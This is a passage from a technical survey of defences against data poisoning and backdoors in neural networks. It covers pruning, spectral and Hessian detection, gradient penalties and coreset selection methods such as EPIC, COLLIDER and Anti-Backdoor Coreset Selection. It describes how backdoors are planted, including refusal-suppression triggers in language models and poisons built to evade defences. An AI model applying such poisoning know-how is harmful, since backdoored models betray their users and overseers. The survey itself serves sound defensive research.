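Riaño and colleagues explain that a clean-label poison does not change the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger in neurons that normal inputs already use. They did not measure this overlap. The lack of direct access also cannot be the whole reason, because the backdoors that Liu and colleagues pruned came from training on poisoned data too, yet they used dormant neurons. A more specific explanation is that this trigger changes the timing of events across the whole recording and adds no new object, so neurons that detect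 ordinary motion will respond to it. The test also covered only one layer and omitted the fine-tuning that normally follows pruning.

A method called Spectral Signatures could still detect the poison from the same layer in some networks. It takes the firing rates that each training example produces, finds the single weighted combination of them that varies most across examples, and scores each example by its value on that combination. In a convolutional network trained on recordings of digits, where pruning had not lowered attack success at all, the method caught every poisoned example and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones. Spectral Signatures worked about as well in one other network but did not consistently separate poisoned examples from clean ones in the remaining four.

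### Few parameters and few directions

A direction in parameter space is a fixed set of proportions in which parameters change together. A single number gives the size of a change along one direction, even if the change alters every parameter in the network. A poison's effect can therefore be simple even when it is spread across many parameters.

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, work this out for linear regression. They start with n examples of random data, half labelled −1 and half +1. The attacker takes a share θ of the examples, all labelled −1, adds the same pattern to each and changes the label to +1. The poisoned data are

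Z = X + α√(θn) · v uᵀ

where each column of X is an example, v is the pattern scaled to length one, α is its strength, and u marks which examples carry it. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of v. Granziol and Flynn prove that as the numbers of examples and inputs grow together, the trained weights β satisfy

βᵀa → C · vᵀa

for any fixed direction a. The systematic effect of the poison on the weights thus lies along v alone.

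Without regularisation, the paper's formula for the constant reduces to C = 2αθ / (1 + α²θ). The factor of 2 appears to be a mistake, because it would let the average prediction on triggered inputs, αC, approach 2, although every poisoned example has the label 1. A direct calculation gives half the paper's value for C, which doesn't change the direction.

Suppose there are a million examples with 10,000 inputs each, and each input has a standard deviation of 1. The attacker poisons 1% of the examples with a trigger that adds 0.1 to every input, so α = 10 and every entry of v is 0.01. Using the halved constant, the poison raises each weight by about 0.0005. Each weight already has a random error of about 0.001, so inspecting weights one at a time wouldn't reveal the change. But the changes add up to 0.05 along v, fifty times that error. They raise the prediction on a triggered input by 0.5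 on average, which is almost always enough to put it on the attacker's side of zero.

An importance ratio like the one Goel and colleagues used would fail to detect this backdoor. The ratio, computed from the model's output on triggered and clean inputs, is 1.01 for every weight, because adding 0.1 to an input barely changes its average square. Measured along v, the same ratio is 101. If the trigger instead added 5 to each of four inputs, α would still be 10, but the whole effect would fall on four weights, each with a ratio of 26. Both poisons are rank one and equally strong, so whether a few parameters hold the effect depends only on how the trigger is spread across the inputs.

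Even a patch can disturb weights elsewhere. Granziol and Flynn treat the trigger as an extra input added to a model that has already been trained, and show that the old weights become

β′ = β̂ − q · β_new

where β_new is the weight on the trigger and q describes how well each old input predicts the trigger's presence. Every old weight may shift, but only along q, and a single number sets how far. On images of handwritten digits with a small square in the corner, this formula predicted the weights from full retraining almost exactly.

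Knowing the direction makes repair easy, at least in a simple model. Granziol and Flynn find it with the input Hessian, which measures curvature with respect to the input instead of the parameters. In a one-layer digit classifier whose backdoor worked about 80% of the time, the direction of greatest curvature visibly contained the trigger. Subtracting that component from each image disabled the backdoor with little loss of accuracy and without changing any weights. In a linear model, though, removing a direction from the input is equivalent to removing it from the weights.

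In deeper networks the method recovered the trigger less precisely, and on CIFAR10 the sign of poisoning disappeared while the attack still worked. Granziol and Flynn say their theory does not extend to deep architectures and covers only poisons that share a common signal. They also found that weight decay, which shrinks all the weights during training, tended to help the poison at ordinary settings, so it is not a substitute for finding the poison's direction.

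Some evidence suggests a similar structure in language models. Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly changes in the input alter the gradient of a model's refusal behaviour with respect to its parameters. Their measure was the largest singular value of this relationship, which is its strength along the most influential direction. Planted triggers usually reduced this value to 80% of normal or less, while most other strings that defeated the model's safety training did not. One backdoor planted with phrases for Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, and all of these phrases and names reduced the value to between 14% and 22% of normal. But because the measure covers only the most influential direction, it cannot show that the others are unimportant.

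### Poison without a spectral sign

Defenders who look for a direction need it to leave a trace. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, shows that it may not. He analyses kernel ridge regression, which predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to each training example, and which he uses as a model of very wide neural networks. Suppose an attacker adds m nearly identical poisons at a point ζ, all with the label y. They change the prediction on a triggered input x₀ by

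Δf = k(x₀, ζ) · y · m / (nλ + k(ζ, ζ) · m)

where k measures similarity and λ sets the strength of regularisation. The effect grows in proportion to m at first and then levels off. If similarity follows a bell curve of width ℓ, the poison adds a curvature of

Λ = (r² / ℓ⁴) · (Δf)²

in the input Hessian, where r is the distance between the triggered input and the poisons. As r shrinks, Δf approaches its maximum and Λ approaches zero.

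The poisons raise a smooth hump in the prediction around ζ. An input near the top gets almost the full height of the hump, but the hump is almost flat there, and this part of the curvature comes from the slope. Moving a triggered input from r = ℓ to r = 0.1ℓ raises the attack's effect from 61% to 99.5% of its maximum and cuts the added curvature by a factor of 37. This can't happen in a linear model, because a trigger can change its output only through a slope.

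Deep networks may create this situation themselves, because training pulls together the internal representations of images with the same label. Granziol poisoned 1% of CIFAR10 and examined the features just before the output layer. On average, triggered images from the other nine classes were 20% to 30% as far from the target class as clean images from those classes. Attack success also rose at poisoning levels too low for the trigger to appear in the Hessian. He did not measure how closely the features match the theory's assumptions.

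This result is about detection and does not show that the damage is spread across many parameters. A kernel regression has one coefficient for each training example, and the poison acts mainly through the m coefficients of the poisoned examples, so its effect is local in those parameters. A defender who does not know which examples are poisoned still cannot use this locality, and the input Hessian will not help find them.

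### A penalty that locates nothing

Granziol's remedy does not require finding the trigger, the poisons or the weights involved. It adds a term to the training objective:

J(w) = E[L(w; x)] + (κ/2) · E‖∇ₓL(w; x)‖²

At each step, training computes how sharply the loss changes with the input and penalises the square of that slope across the whole batch. The penalty acts on all the parameters and makes the model less sensitive to its inputs in general. This weakens a backdoor, which needs a small change in the input to produce a large change in the output, but it also impairs ordinary learning. For kernel regression, Granziol proves that a larger penalty weight κ always leaves a larger error on the training data.

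He also argues that the penalty works by increasing the width ℓ, and that a larger ℓ makes it harder for a poison to be close enough to escape detection. This seems backwards, since a larger ℓ makes any fixed distance r smaller relative to ℓ. The penalty more likely works because a smoother model cannot raise its prediction around the poisons without also getting nearby clean examples wrong.

The table gives his results for a 110-layer network with 2% of the training images poisoned. The network also trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, which made the penalty more effective.

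| Training length | Penalty κ | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 epochs | 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% |
| 90 epochs | 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% |
| 90 epochs | 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% |
| 450 epochs | 10,000 | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 450 epochs | 30,000 | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 450 epochs | 100,000 | 79.05% | 70.68% |

In the shorter runs, increasing κ from 10,000 to 100,000 almost eliminated the attack and reduced accuracy by 5.7 points. The total loss is larger, because even the weakest penalty here reduces accuracy compared with no penalty. Training for five times as long at the strongest setting recovered 3.9 points, but attack success returned to 71%. The results of that long run almost exactly matched those of the shorter run with κ = 30,000. Granziol claims that combining the penalty with altered images produces the first known networks immune to data poisoning, but these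 figures do not support that claim. They do show that a defence can suppress a backdoor without locating it, if the developer can retrain the model and accept the loss of accuracy.

### Where the two views disagree

The evidence for and against a local effect comes from different attacks on different networks, and researchers have counted different things.

| Attack | Network | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
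| White patch (Goel and colleagues) | Image classifiers | Weight | A few extreme weights; shrinking them removes the backdoor |
| Refusal suppression (Hughes and colleagues) | Language models | Head or layer | Falls faster than general knowledge |
| Sentiment steering (Hughes and colleagues) | Language models | Head or layer | Falls no faster than general knowledge |
| Table backdoor (*CatBack*) | Two transformers | Neuron | Mostly survives; removed from one on small tasks |
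| Changed timing (Riaño and colleagues) | Spiking networks | Neuron | Survives deletion of the least active neurons |
| Changed timing (Riaño and colleagues) | Spiking networks | Direction | Exposes the poison in two of six networks |
| Added pattern (Granziol and Flynn) | Linear regression | Direction | One direction, whether it involves few weights or all |

Some of the conflict comes from the choice of unit. A poison that shifts 10,000 weights along one direction is widespread if we count weights but simple if we count directions. The results on changed timing are evidence against the idea that backdoors depend on dormant neurons, but they provide little evidence about individual weights. A neuron that the model uses on clean inputs can still have a few incoming weights that matter only when the trigger is present. Deleting the neuron would reduce clean accuracy, but shrinking those weights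 might not.

Differences between attacks are harder to explain away. Hughes and colleagues applied the same deletions to refusal and sentiment backdoors and got different results. Schoepf and colleagues removed the effect of a white patch more completely than that of a faint wave pattern from the same kind of network. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a class of attacks that spread their signal across several layers or through properties of the entire image, such as its style. Architecture also seems to matter, since the two transformers in *CatBack* responded differently to the same defence. Most of the other studies changed the attack and the network together, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

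Researchers still disagree about whether a small edit can remove an unfamiliar backdoor without spoiling the model. Deleting heads, layers or inactive neurons usually failed to do this for sentiment, table and timing backdoors. The method with the best record on patch backdoors, shrinking individual weights by their importance ratio when some of the poisoned data is known, was not tried in those experiments. The case for a widespread effect would be much stronger if this method failed too. If it worked, the earlier methods probably failed because pruning whole components is too crude.

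## The view that selecting clean training data is enough

The views so far concern which parameters to change in a model that is already poisoned. Advocates of data selection would rather avoid training a poisoned model.

Each example changes the parameters only through its own gradient. So if training starts from random values and the set of examples in use, S, never contains a poison, the poison cannot damage any parameter, however many it would otherwise have affected. The defender also does not need to know the trigger, the target or the attacker's class.

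The argument is hard to fault, but it leaves the defender with the difficult task of choosing S. The defender has to exclude nearly every poison, usually without a trusted sample to compare against, and still keep enough variety to train an accurate model. Coresets suit this task because they don't have to include every clean example. A defender can discard a doubtful picture of a frog if similar pictures remain. Even if S excludes every poison, the poisons can still act indirectly by affecting which clean examples the method selects. Most methods also choose S by tracking how a network learns from the poisoned data, so the argument applies in full only if the developer then discards that network and trains a new one from scratch on S.

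### EPIC and isolated gradients

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, introduced Effective Poison Identification (EPIC), a defence aimed mainly at attacks on one chosen image. The attacker in such a case would like to insert the target image x_t into the training set with a false label y_adv. Since a reviewer might notice that, the poisons have to imitate its gradient instead:

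∇L(x_t, y_adv, θ) ≈ average over the poisons of ∇L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

where δᵢ is a small alteration to a correctly labelled image. An attack called gradient matching optimises the alterations for exactly this. Another, Bullseye Polytope, surrounds the target with poisons in the network's internal features, which has a similar effect on the gradients.

Most poisons fail at this imitation. Yang and colleagues searched sets of 500 poisons for the smallest subset that made the attack work. When the whole network trained from scratch, 8% of the poisons were effective, or about 40 images in a training set of 50,000. When only the last layer trained, about 90% were effective, because the poisons had far fewer numbers to match.

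Effective poisons also become conspicuous. Each one starts as a different image, and during training its gradient moves away from those of its own class and towards the target's. The paths differ, so after a few epochs (passes through the training set) an effective poison resembles neither its class nor the other poisons. EPIC exploits this isolation in four steps:

1. Train on all the data, poisons included, for a warm-up of 10 to 30 epochs.
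2. Within each class, select a fixed share of the images as medoids. These are the images whose gradients best represent the rest, in the sense that the total distance from every image to its nearest medoid is as small as possible.
3. Assign every image to its nearest medoid, and permanently drop each medoid that represents only itself.
4. Train on the remaining images for a few epochs, then return to step 2.

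Suppose a class has nine images with similar gradients and one poison far from them all. With two medoids, the best choice is one of the nine plus the poison, because no other image can represent the poison. Step 3 then removes the poison, but it can also wrongly remove an unusual but innocent photograph. Finding the best medoids exactly is impractical, so EPIC selects them greedily, one at a time, and compares only the gradients at the input to the last layer.

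Simpler rules, such as dropping the images with the highest loss or those the network was least confident about, removed more clean data and missed many of the effective poisons.

Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on CIFAR10 with 1% of the images poisoned. They used 100 poisoned data sets for gradient matching and for Bullseye Polytope on the last layer, and 20 for each of the other attacks. Feature collision is the attack by Shafahi and colleagues that makes a dog image resemble a fish inside the network. Sleeper Agent is a backdoor attack whose training images have no visible trigger.

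| Attack | Part trained | Attack success without EPIC | Attack success with EPIC | Accuracy without EPIC | Accuracy with EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 45% | 1% | 94.95% | 90.26% |
| Sleeper Agent | Whole network, from scratch | 78.54% | 11.55% | 94.42% | 88.28% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 86% | 1% | 94.69% | 94.80% |
| Feature collision | Last layer | 40% | 0% | 94.68% | 94.81% |
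| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, pre-trained | 80% | 0% | 92.24% | 92.38% |

EPIC reduced accuracy only when the network trained from scratch and so had to learn its features from the images EPIC kept. Against gradient matching, raising the share of medoids from 10% to 30% lowered attack success from 2.3% to 0.7%, but also lowered accuracy from 92.50% to 87.05%.

The best rival defence, from *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), creates new poisons during training and teaches the network to resist them. In shorter runs of 40 epochs, EPIC's main advantage over one setting of this defence was speed. EPIC with 20% medoids took 19 minutes and held gradient matching to a 1.3% success rate, with 88.95% accuracy. The rival took two hours and held it to 1%, with 90.67% accuracy.

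### What EPIC's theorem guarantees

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem, which they present as a guarantee that EPIC preserves the course of ordinary training. It assumes that the loss satisfies

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ · L(θ)

for some positive μ, which means that training cannot get stuck where the loss is above zero. Let ρ be the largest change in the gradient that dropping examples causes, and let G be the largest length the gradient can have. Gradient descent with a constant step size η then satisfies

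L(θ_t) ≤ (1 − ημ)^t · L(θ₀) + ρ(2G − ρ) / (2μ)

The first term shrinks towards zero as training continues. The second sets a floor on the bound, which disappears if the method drops no data. The theorem therefore guarantees that the training loss will fall below a bound that shrinks at the same rate as the bound for the full data, until it reaches the floor. It does not bound attack success, test error, or the distance between the final parameters and either the clean or the poisoned solution.

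The proof wrongly assumes that each step lowers the loss on all the data by an amount that depends only on the length of the gradient on the retained examples. This holds only for the loss on the retained examples. If the gradient on all the data had the same length but pointed in the opposite direction, the step would raise the full loss. Defining ρ as the length of the difference between the two gradients fixes this. For a smooth loss and small enough steps, the usual argument then gives a floor of ρ²/(2μ), which is no higher than the published one if ρ is at most G.

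Any faithful coreset has a more awkward problem. L includes the poisons, so training that closely resembles training on the full data would seem to reproduce the attack. The bound is tightest when EPIC drops nothing, and the gradient matching attack then succeeds 45% of the time.

Yang and colleagues base their reply on the small number of effective poisons. Forty images contribute little to an average over 50,000, so removing them barely changes the full gradient, and the large clusters of similar images that dominate the loss remain. The target is a test image, so the network's prediction for it does not enter L. Two training runs can therefore have almost the same loss curve and still classify the target differently. Clean-label poisons also have correct labels, so a network unaffected by the attack can fit them well.

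This explains the paradox without the theorem, which would also hold for a rule that dropped forty random clean images and kept every poison. The reason to expect protection is that the effective poisons are isolated, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

The reply is also weaker for ordinary backdoors, in which the poisoned images have false labels. If 5% of the training images carry a trigger and a false label, a clean network disagrees with nearly all of those labels, so its loss on the full data stays high. A very low loss on the full data would then be a bad sign, because the network must have learned the trigger or memorised the false labels.

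### COLLIDER and a second sign of poison

Backdoors also weaken the signal that EPIC uses. In *COLLIDER*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022) found that triggered images have unusual gradients at first, but the difference fades after a few epochs. Their defence therefore also uses local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance.

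In a plane, doubling the radius of a circle around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours, or 2². In five dimensions the factor is 2⁵, or 32. The exponent gives the dimension, and COLLIDER estimates it from the distances r₁ to r_N between an image and its N nearest neighbours in the network's features:

LID(x) = −1 / (average over i of log(rᵢ / r_N))

The value is high when most of the neighbours lie near the outer edge. Earlier research had found that networks gradually gather clean images into regions of low dimension. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that a backdoored image lies outside these regions and so should have a higher value. Backdoored images usually did have higher values in tests on three backdoors, although the gap was smaller when the trigger was faint.

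COLLIDER selects a coreset S of fixed size by minimising

Σᵢ min over j in S of [ ‖∇Lᵢ − ∇Lⱼ‖ + λ · LID(xⱼ) ]

The network starts from random values. Before every epoch, COLLIDER selects 30% or 40% of each class and trains only on those images. For the first 30 to 50 epochs it selects them using only gradients, until the features are good enough for measuring dimension. It then adds the second term and also starts permanently removing the images whose dimension has been highest over recent epochs.

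The table shows clean accuracy followed by attack success. The *BadNets*-style white-patch attack and the label-consistent attack, which leaves labels correct, were tested on CIFAR10. The third attack adds faint wavy stripes to photographs of house numbers. In every case, 10% of the images in the target class carried the trigger.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Gradients only | COLLIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
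| *BadNets* | 92.2% / 100.0% | 84.9% / 74.9% | 80.7% / 4.8% |
| Label-consistent | 92.5% / 100% | 83.9% / 7.8% | 82.1% / 5.2% |
| Stripes | 95.8% / 77.4% | 92.3% / 24.3% | 89.7% / 6.2% |

The result for gradients alone on *BadNets* had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points over five runs. One likely reason is that EPIC and COLLIDER use the same gradient objective in opposite ways. EPIC is designed to delete isolated poisons when they become medoids, whereas COLLIDER trains on the medoids. A poison that no other example can represent may therefore enter COLLIDER's coreset. The dimensionality term counteracts this by penalising such a choice.

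Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight, but it ranged from 6 to nearly 12 percentage points. Spectral Signatures, which exposed the timing backdoor in two spiking networks, did better on the two CIFAR10 attacks. Filtering the data with it before a second training run left attack success at about 1% with almost no loss of accuracy, but the method failed completely on the stripes. COLLIDER needs only one training run and took about 22% less time on average.

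COLLIDER's results were also weaker on larger photographs. On twelve classes from ImageNet, with 40% of the target class poisoned, it reduced attack success from 49% to 19%. Dolatabadi and colleagues then tried to recover some accuracy by using the unselected images without their labels. This raised accuracy on *BadNets* to 84.7%, but it also raised attack success with the stripes to 31%. An unlabelled image still contains its trigger, and the network may itself assign the attacker's label to the image.

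### Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection

EPIC treats unusual images as suspicious. Zhao and Wressnegger instead rely on how quickly a network becomes certain about poisoned images, since a trigger is a simple shortcut to a label. Many coreset methods already favour images the network is uncertain about, because it can learn the most from them. These methods should therefore tend to avoid backdoors, even if nobody designed them as defences.

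Zhao and Wressnegger tested this on CIFAR10 with a faint image blended into 5% of the pictures. Coresets chosen for uncertainty contained a smaller share of poison than the full data, but the amount varied from run to run and was often enough to plant the backdoor. Choosing images to cover the whole range of the data did worse, since that range includes the poisons. An existing method that adds up prediction errors over several epochs kept attack success between 2% and 6%, but it failed against WaNet, which uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger.

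Their own criterion, cumulative entropy, adds up uncertainty over time. If p(c|x) is the probability that the network gives to class c, its uncertainty about image x is the entropy

H(x) = −Σ_c p(c|x) · log p(c|x)

With ten classes, H is 0 when the network assigns all the probability to one class and about 2.3 when it assigns every class the same probability. At each epoch, the method rescales these values so that the lowest in the data set is 0 and the highest is 1, then averages each image's values over all the epochs so far. Averaging helps because H eventually falls close to 0 for most clean images too, so the value from a single late epoch separates them poorly from poisons.

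The full defence, Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection, works as follows:

1. **Warm-up:** train a network on all the data for 10 epochs. Compute the average uncertainty of the images it classifies correctly, and count how many images exceed that average. This number becomes the size of the coreset.
2. **Selection:** continue for 40 epochs. In each, train once on all the data, make the network partly unlearn the images with above-average uncertainty, and then update every image's score.
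3. **Final training:** keep the images with the highest scores, discard the network, and train a new one from scratch on those images for 200 epochs.

The unlearning step removes what the network knows about images that are probably clean, to widen the gap between them and the poisons. It replaces each image's correct label with a much less definite one. With ten classes and Zhao and Wressnegger's setting, the correct class gets a target probability of 19% and every other class gets 9%. The network therefore stays uncertain about clean images for longer, while it remains sure of most poisons. A penalty on large changes to the weights keeps the network from collapsing. Any other harm to its accuracy is unimportant, because the developer will throw the network away.

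On CIFAR10, the method selected between 54% and 58% of the images, depending on the attack. The share of poison in the coreset was 0.00% for four of the eight attacks and at most 0.54% for the others. The highest share came from Adaptive Blend, an attack that shows only parts of a faint trigger on each training image. It left about 150 of the 2,500 poisoned images in the coreset.

Zhao and Wressnegger compared the method with five other defences that act during training, including Harvey, which they had developed earlier. The table gives results across the eight attacks on CIFAR10.

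| Defence | How it works | Mean accuracy | Mean attack success | Worst attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trains on everything | 94.41% | 95% or more | Up to 100% |
| ABL | Isolates the images with the lowest loss and unlearns them | 88.63% | 25.58% | 62.35% |
| DBD | Learns features without labels, then splits the data | 92.45% | 28.66% | 99.82% |
| CBD | Trains a clean model to be independent of a backdoored one | 90.40% | 43.94% | 83.08% |
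| V&B | Uses a backdoored model to find suspicious images | 93.92% | 21.48% | 96.03% |
| Harvey | Trains a model to favour the backdoor, then splits the data | 93.66% | 15.32% | 75.42% |
| Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection | Keeps the images with the highest cumulative entropy | 94.38% | 1.84% | 5.71% |

The worst-case column is the most informative because a defender does not know in advance which attack to expect. Each rival method defeated some attacks almost completely but failed on at least one other. Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection had no such failure and lost almost no accuracy, despite discarding nearly half the data.

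The whole defence was also fast, taking 3% less time than the 1.47 hours of ordinary training on CIFAR10, because the final network had fewer images to learn from. DBD took twelve times as long as ordinary training. The time saved depends on how much of the data is redundant. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with many more classes, the method kept 82% of the images in one test and took 25% longer than ordinary training. When Zhao and Wressnegger changed the size rule so that it kept only 49% of those images, accuracy fell from 61% to 39%.

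They also compared their method with two that repair a finished model using some clean data, one of which was adversarial neuron pruning. Repair and selection both removed most of the backdoor's effect. Over four attacks, attack success rates were 0.5% to 4.4% after repair and 0.8% to 1.2% with the coreset. Accuracy was 88.6% to 94.9% after repair and 94.1% to 94.6% with the coreset. So the case for selection here is mostly that it loses less accuracy and needs no clean data.

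There is less evidence for data other than images. Zhao and Wressnegger fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge the sentiment of film reviews. After the defence, the attack succeeded 4.9% of the time when the trigger was a rare word, but 12.7% when it was a particular sentence structure. With a rival defence designed for text, the rates were 7.4% and 10.0%. A rare word is a much simpler shortcut than a grammatical pattern, so a network may well take longer to become certain about the pattern.

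Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that their method has no theoretical foundation. It assumes that a network learns poisons faster than useful clean examples, which is based on observations of known backdoors. This may not hold for attacks on one chosen image, which use correctly labelled poisons and no trigger. The main tests of the method did not include such attacks.

### Fresh weights or exposed ones

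The claim that the poison never shapes the final training fits the three methods to different degrees.

| Method | Exposure before or during selection | Where the final model's weights come from | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 10 to 30 epochs on all the poisoned data | The same run continues | 200 epochs in all, or 40 in shorter tests |
| COLLIDER | Whatever poison enters each epoch's coreset | A single run from random values | 120 epochs, or 200 for the larger photographs |
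| Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection | 50 epochs on all the poisoned data, in a temporary network | A new network with random values | 200 epochs on the coreset |

Only Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection comes close to putting the argument into practice, though a few poisoned examples remain in its coreset. For image classifiers, the final training has no poisoned parameter values to keep or change. For BERT, it starts from the original pre-trained model, which had not seen the poisoned data. The method's success therefore shows that a developer who controls training can avoid searching for high-impact parameters, but it gives no evidence that a defence can succeed while leaving those parameters at their poisoned values.

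EPIC bears more directly on that question, because it continues training from weights already trained on every poison. In the 200-epoch runs, however, the warm-up ended early and the step size stayed at its initial value until epoch 100, so most of the network's large changes were still to come. Yang and colleagues also report that the effective poisons become isolated before they change the network's behaviour.

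The 40-epoch runs are a harder test. With 30% medoids, the warm-up lasts 30 epochs, and the step size had fallen tenfold at epoch 25. If Yang and colleagues used the same warm-up in these runs, as their description implies, EPIC was active only for the last ten epochs, when the steps were small. Attack success was still 1%, compared with 25% without a defence. Either the poisons had not yet taken effect by epoch 30, or a fairly short period of cleaner training reversed their effect. Measuring attack success at the end of the warm-up would show which explanation is right.

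None of the three methods starts with a fully trained poisoned model. EPIC's theorem also does not imply that the method's final parameters are close to the poisoned solution, because networks with similar losses can have very different weights. Bounding that distance requires further assumptions about the shape of the loss.

### Tests by other researchers

*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) describes EPIC as the state of the art in detecting clean-label poison and uses it as a baseline for attacks on single images.

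Results were less favourable for a more realistic kind of target. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, point out that an attacker is rarely interested in one exact photograph, because a real car appears from many angles and against many backgrounds. For each of 20 cars, they gave the attacker ten photographs and measured success on about 100 others of the same car. Their attack matches the size of the target's gradient as well as its direction. With 1% of CIFAR10 poisoned and no defence, it succeeded on 90% of the unseen photographs.

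EPIC reduced this considerably, but about 20% of the photographs were still affected. One success in five may be enough for an attacker who wants a camera to misread a passing car. The figure can't be compared directly with the 1% that Yang and colleagues report for gradient matching, because they allowed smaller alterations to the images and tested a single photograph per target. When they allowed alterations as large as those in the car experiments, the attack succeeded after EPIC 10% of the time with one setting and 0% with another.

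Chen and colleagues also tried cruder defences that alter every training image instead of selecting a subset. Reducing the number of brightness levels left attack success at 2.5% and lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.3%. JPEG compression left attack success at 0.1% but lowered accuracy to 83.6%. These poisons depend on precise, faint alterations, which coarse processing destroys. A developer worried only about such attacks might therefore do as well without a coreset, although the same processing would probably leave a large visible trigger intact.

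*SAGE* (2026) raises doubts about how selective EPIC is. Against gradient matching on CIFAR10, EPIC removed more than 19,000 of the 50,000 images to deal with 500 poisons. The SAGE defence removed fewer than 900 on average, found at least 480 of the poisons, and held attack success to at most 5%. SAGE has the advantage of starting from a small set of examples verified as clean or poisoned, which EPIC doesn't need. Even so, EPIC's removal of more than 19,000 images is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' statement that it drops only a small number of clean examples. Removing so many images would help to explain why accuracy falls by several points when the network trains from scratch. It also makes the floor in the theorem more important, because removing more than a third of the data could change the gradient much more than removing forty poisons.

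### Attackers who know the defence

Testing a defence only against a fixed set of old attacks is lenient, because a real attacker may study the defence first. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* observed in 2021 that researchers on data poisoning had tested against such attackers less rigorously than researchers who study attacks on finished models. The paper's own defence did well against an attacker of this kind, who had to prepare the poisons on a network trained with the same defence. Those poisons were much harder to optimise.

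Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training procedure and the defence, but most of their tests use public sets of poisons that were not designed to evade EPIC. They argue that evading it would require effective poisons with similar gradients, so that none appears isolated, and that producing these would take a lot of computation and might weaken the attack. This is plausible but untested, and they leave one way of producing such poisons to future work. The attack by Chen and colleagues was not designed to evade EPIC either, so its 20% success rate does not show how often an attack designed to do so would succeed.

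Zhao and Wressnegger tested attackers who know their selection rule. These attackers tried to make the network less certain about the poisons or slower to learn them, for example by hiding the trigger in images that are already hard to classify. Attack success stayed below about 12% in most tests. The most damaging variation raised it to 30% for one backdoor, compared with 71% for the same variation without a defence.

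That comparison also indicates a trade-off for the attacker. The same backdoor normally succeeds almost every time on an undefended network, so the changes that helped it evade selection also made it less reliable. A milder version succeeded 89% of the time without the defence but only 10% with it. Adaptive Blend did not follow this smooth pattern. With the mildest change, it succeeded on 66% of triggered images without the defence and 14% with it. With a stronger change, it succeeded on 34% without the defence and 16% with it.

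## Whether training near the poisoned solution can succeed in theory

A pessimist could argue that coreset defences fail because poisons act mainly through a few high-impact parameters. A good coreset approximates the full data, so training on it would end near the poisoned solution. The high-impact parameters would then keep roughly their poisoned values, and the attack would still work.

No single paper appears to prove the whole argument, so each step needs separate support. Goel and colleagues removed a backdoor by shrinking selected weights, which supports the first step for one simple attack. Results from Dolatabadi and colleagues support the second step for convex losses. No theorem supports the last step, from nearby parameters to a working attack. Zhao and Wressnegger's coreset defence does not fit the argument because it is not designed to imitate the poisoned data.

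### How near a coreset's solution must be

Let L_p be the average loss on all the training data, poison included, and L_S the weighted loss on a coreset S. Suppose the gradients of these two losses never differ by more than d. Suppose also that L_p is strongly convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl and curves upwards by at least some amount m > 0 in every direction. The distance between the coreset's solution θ_S and the poisoned solution θ_p then follows in three steps:

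1. θ_S minimises L_S, so the gradient of L_S is zero there, and the gradient of L_p there has length at most d.
2. In a bowl with curvature at least m, the gradient at any point is at least m times the distance to the bottom, so ‖∇L_p(θ_S)‖ ≥ m · ‖θ_S − θ_p‖.
3. Therefore ‖θ_S − θ_p‖ ≤ d/m.

With d = 0.1 and m = 0.5, for example, the coreset's solution lies within 0.2 of the poisoned one.

Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a related result for gradient descent that chooses a new coreset at every step. For strongly convex losses, the lowest loss reached after long training exceeds the minimum by at most about Δ · d, where Δ bounds the distance from the optimal parameters. The parameters that reach this loss are therefore within about √(2Δd/m) of the optimal ones, or 0.63 in the same example with Δ = 1. This bound is looser, but it covers the whole course of training.

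So far the pessimist seems to be right. But the same reasoning also puts the clean solution θ_c near the poisoned one. Suppose a share ε of the data is poison and no gradient is longer than G. Removing all the poisons changes the average gradient by at most 2εG, so the clean data are themselves a coreset with d = 2εG, and

‖θ_c − θ_p‖ ≤ 2εG/m

The factor of 2 is unnecessary because the gradient of the clean loss is zero at θ_c, leaving only the poisons' gradient. With 1% poison, G = 10 and m = 0.5, the clean solution therefore also lies within 0.2 of the poisoned one. A developer who knows only that a coreset's solution is in that region cannot tell whether it is the clean solution, the poisoned solution or something in between.

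A coreset can still match the gradient of the full data too closely. If its solution is exactly the clean solution θ_c, its gradient is zero there, while the gradient of the full data is ε · ∇L_q(θ_c), where L_q is the average loss on the poisons. The coreset's gradient error must therefore be at least the size of ε · ∇L_q(θ_c), and a coreset with a smaller error cannot lead to the clean solution. This part of the pessimist's argument holds without any assumption about curvature.

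### Small changes in clean loss, larger ones in attacked outputs

When the poison share is small, the direction of the shift matters as well as its length. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that for smooth losses with positive curvature

θ_p − θ_c ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · g

where H is the Hessian of the clean loss at θ_c, and g is the gradient on the poisons minus the gradient on the clean data. H⁻¹ magnifies the shift along nearly flat directions, as in Koh and Liang's formula.

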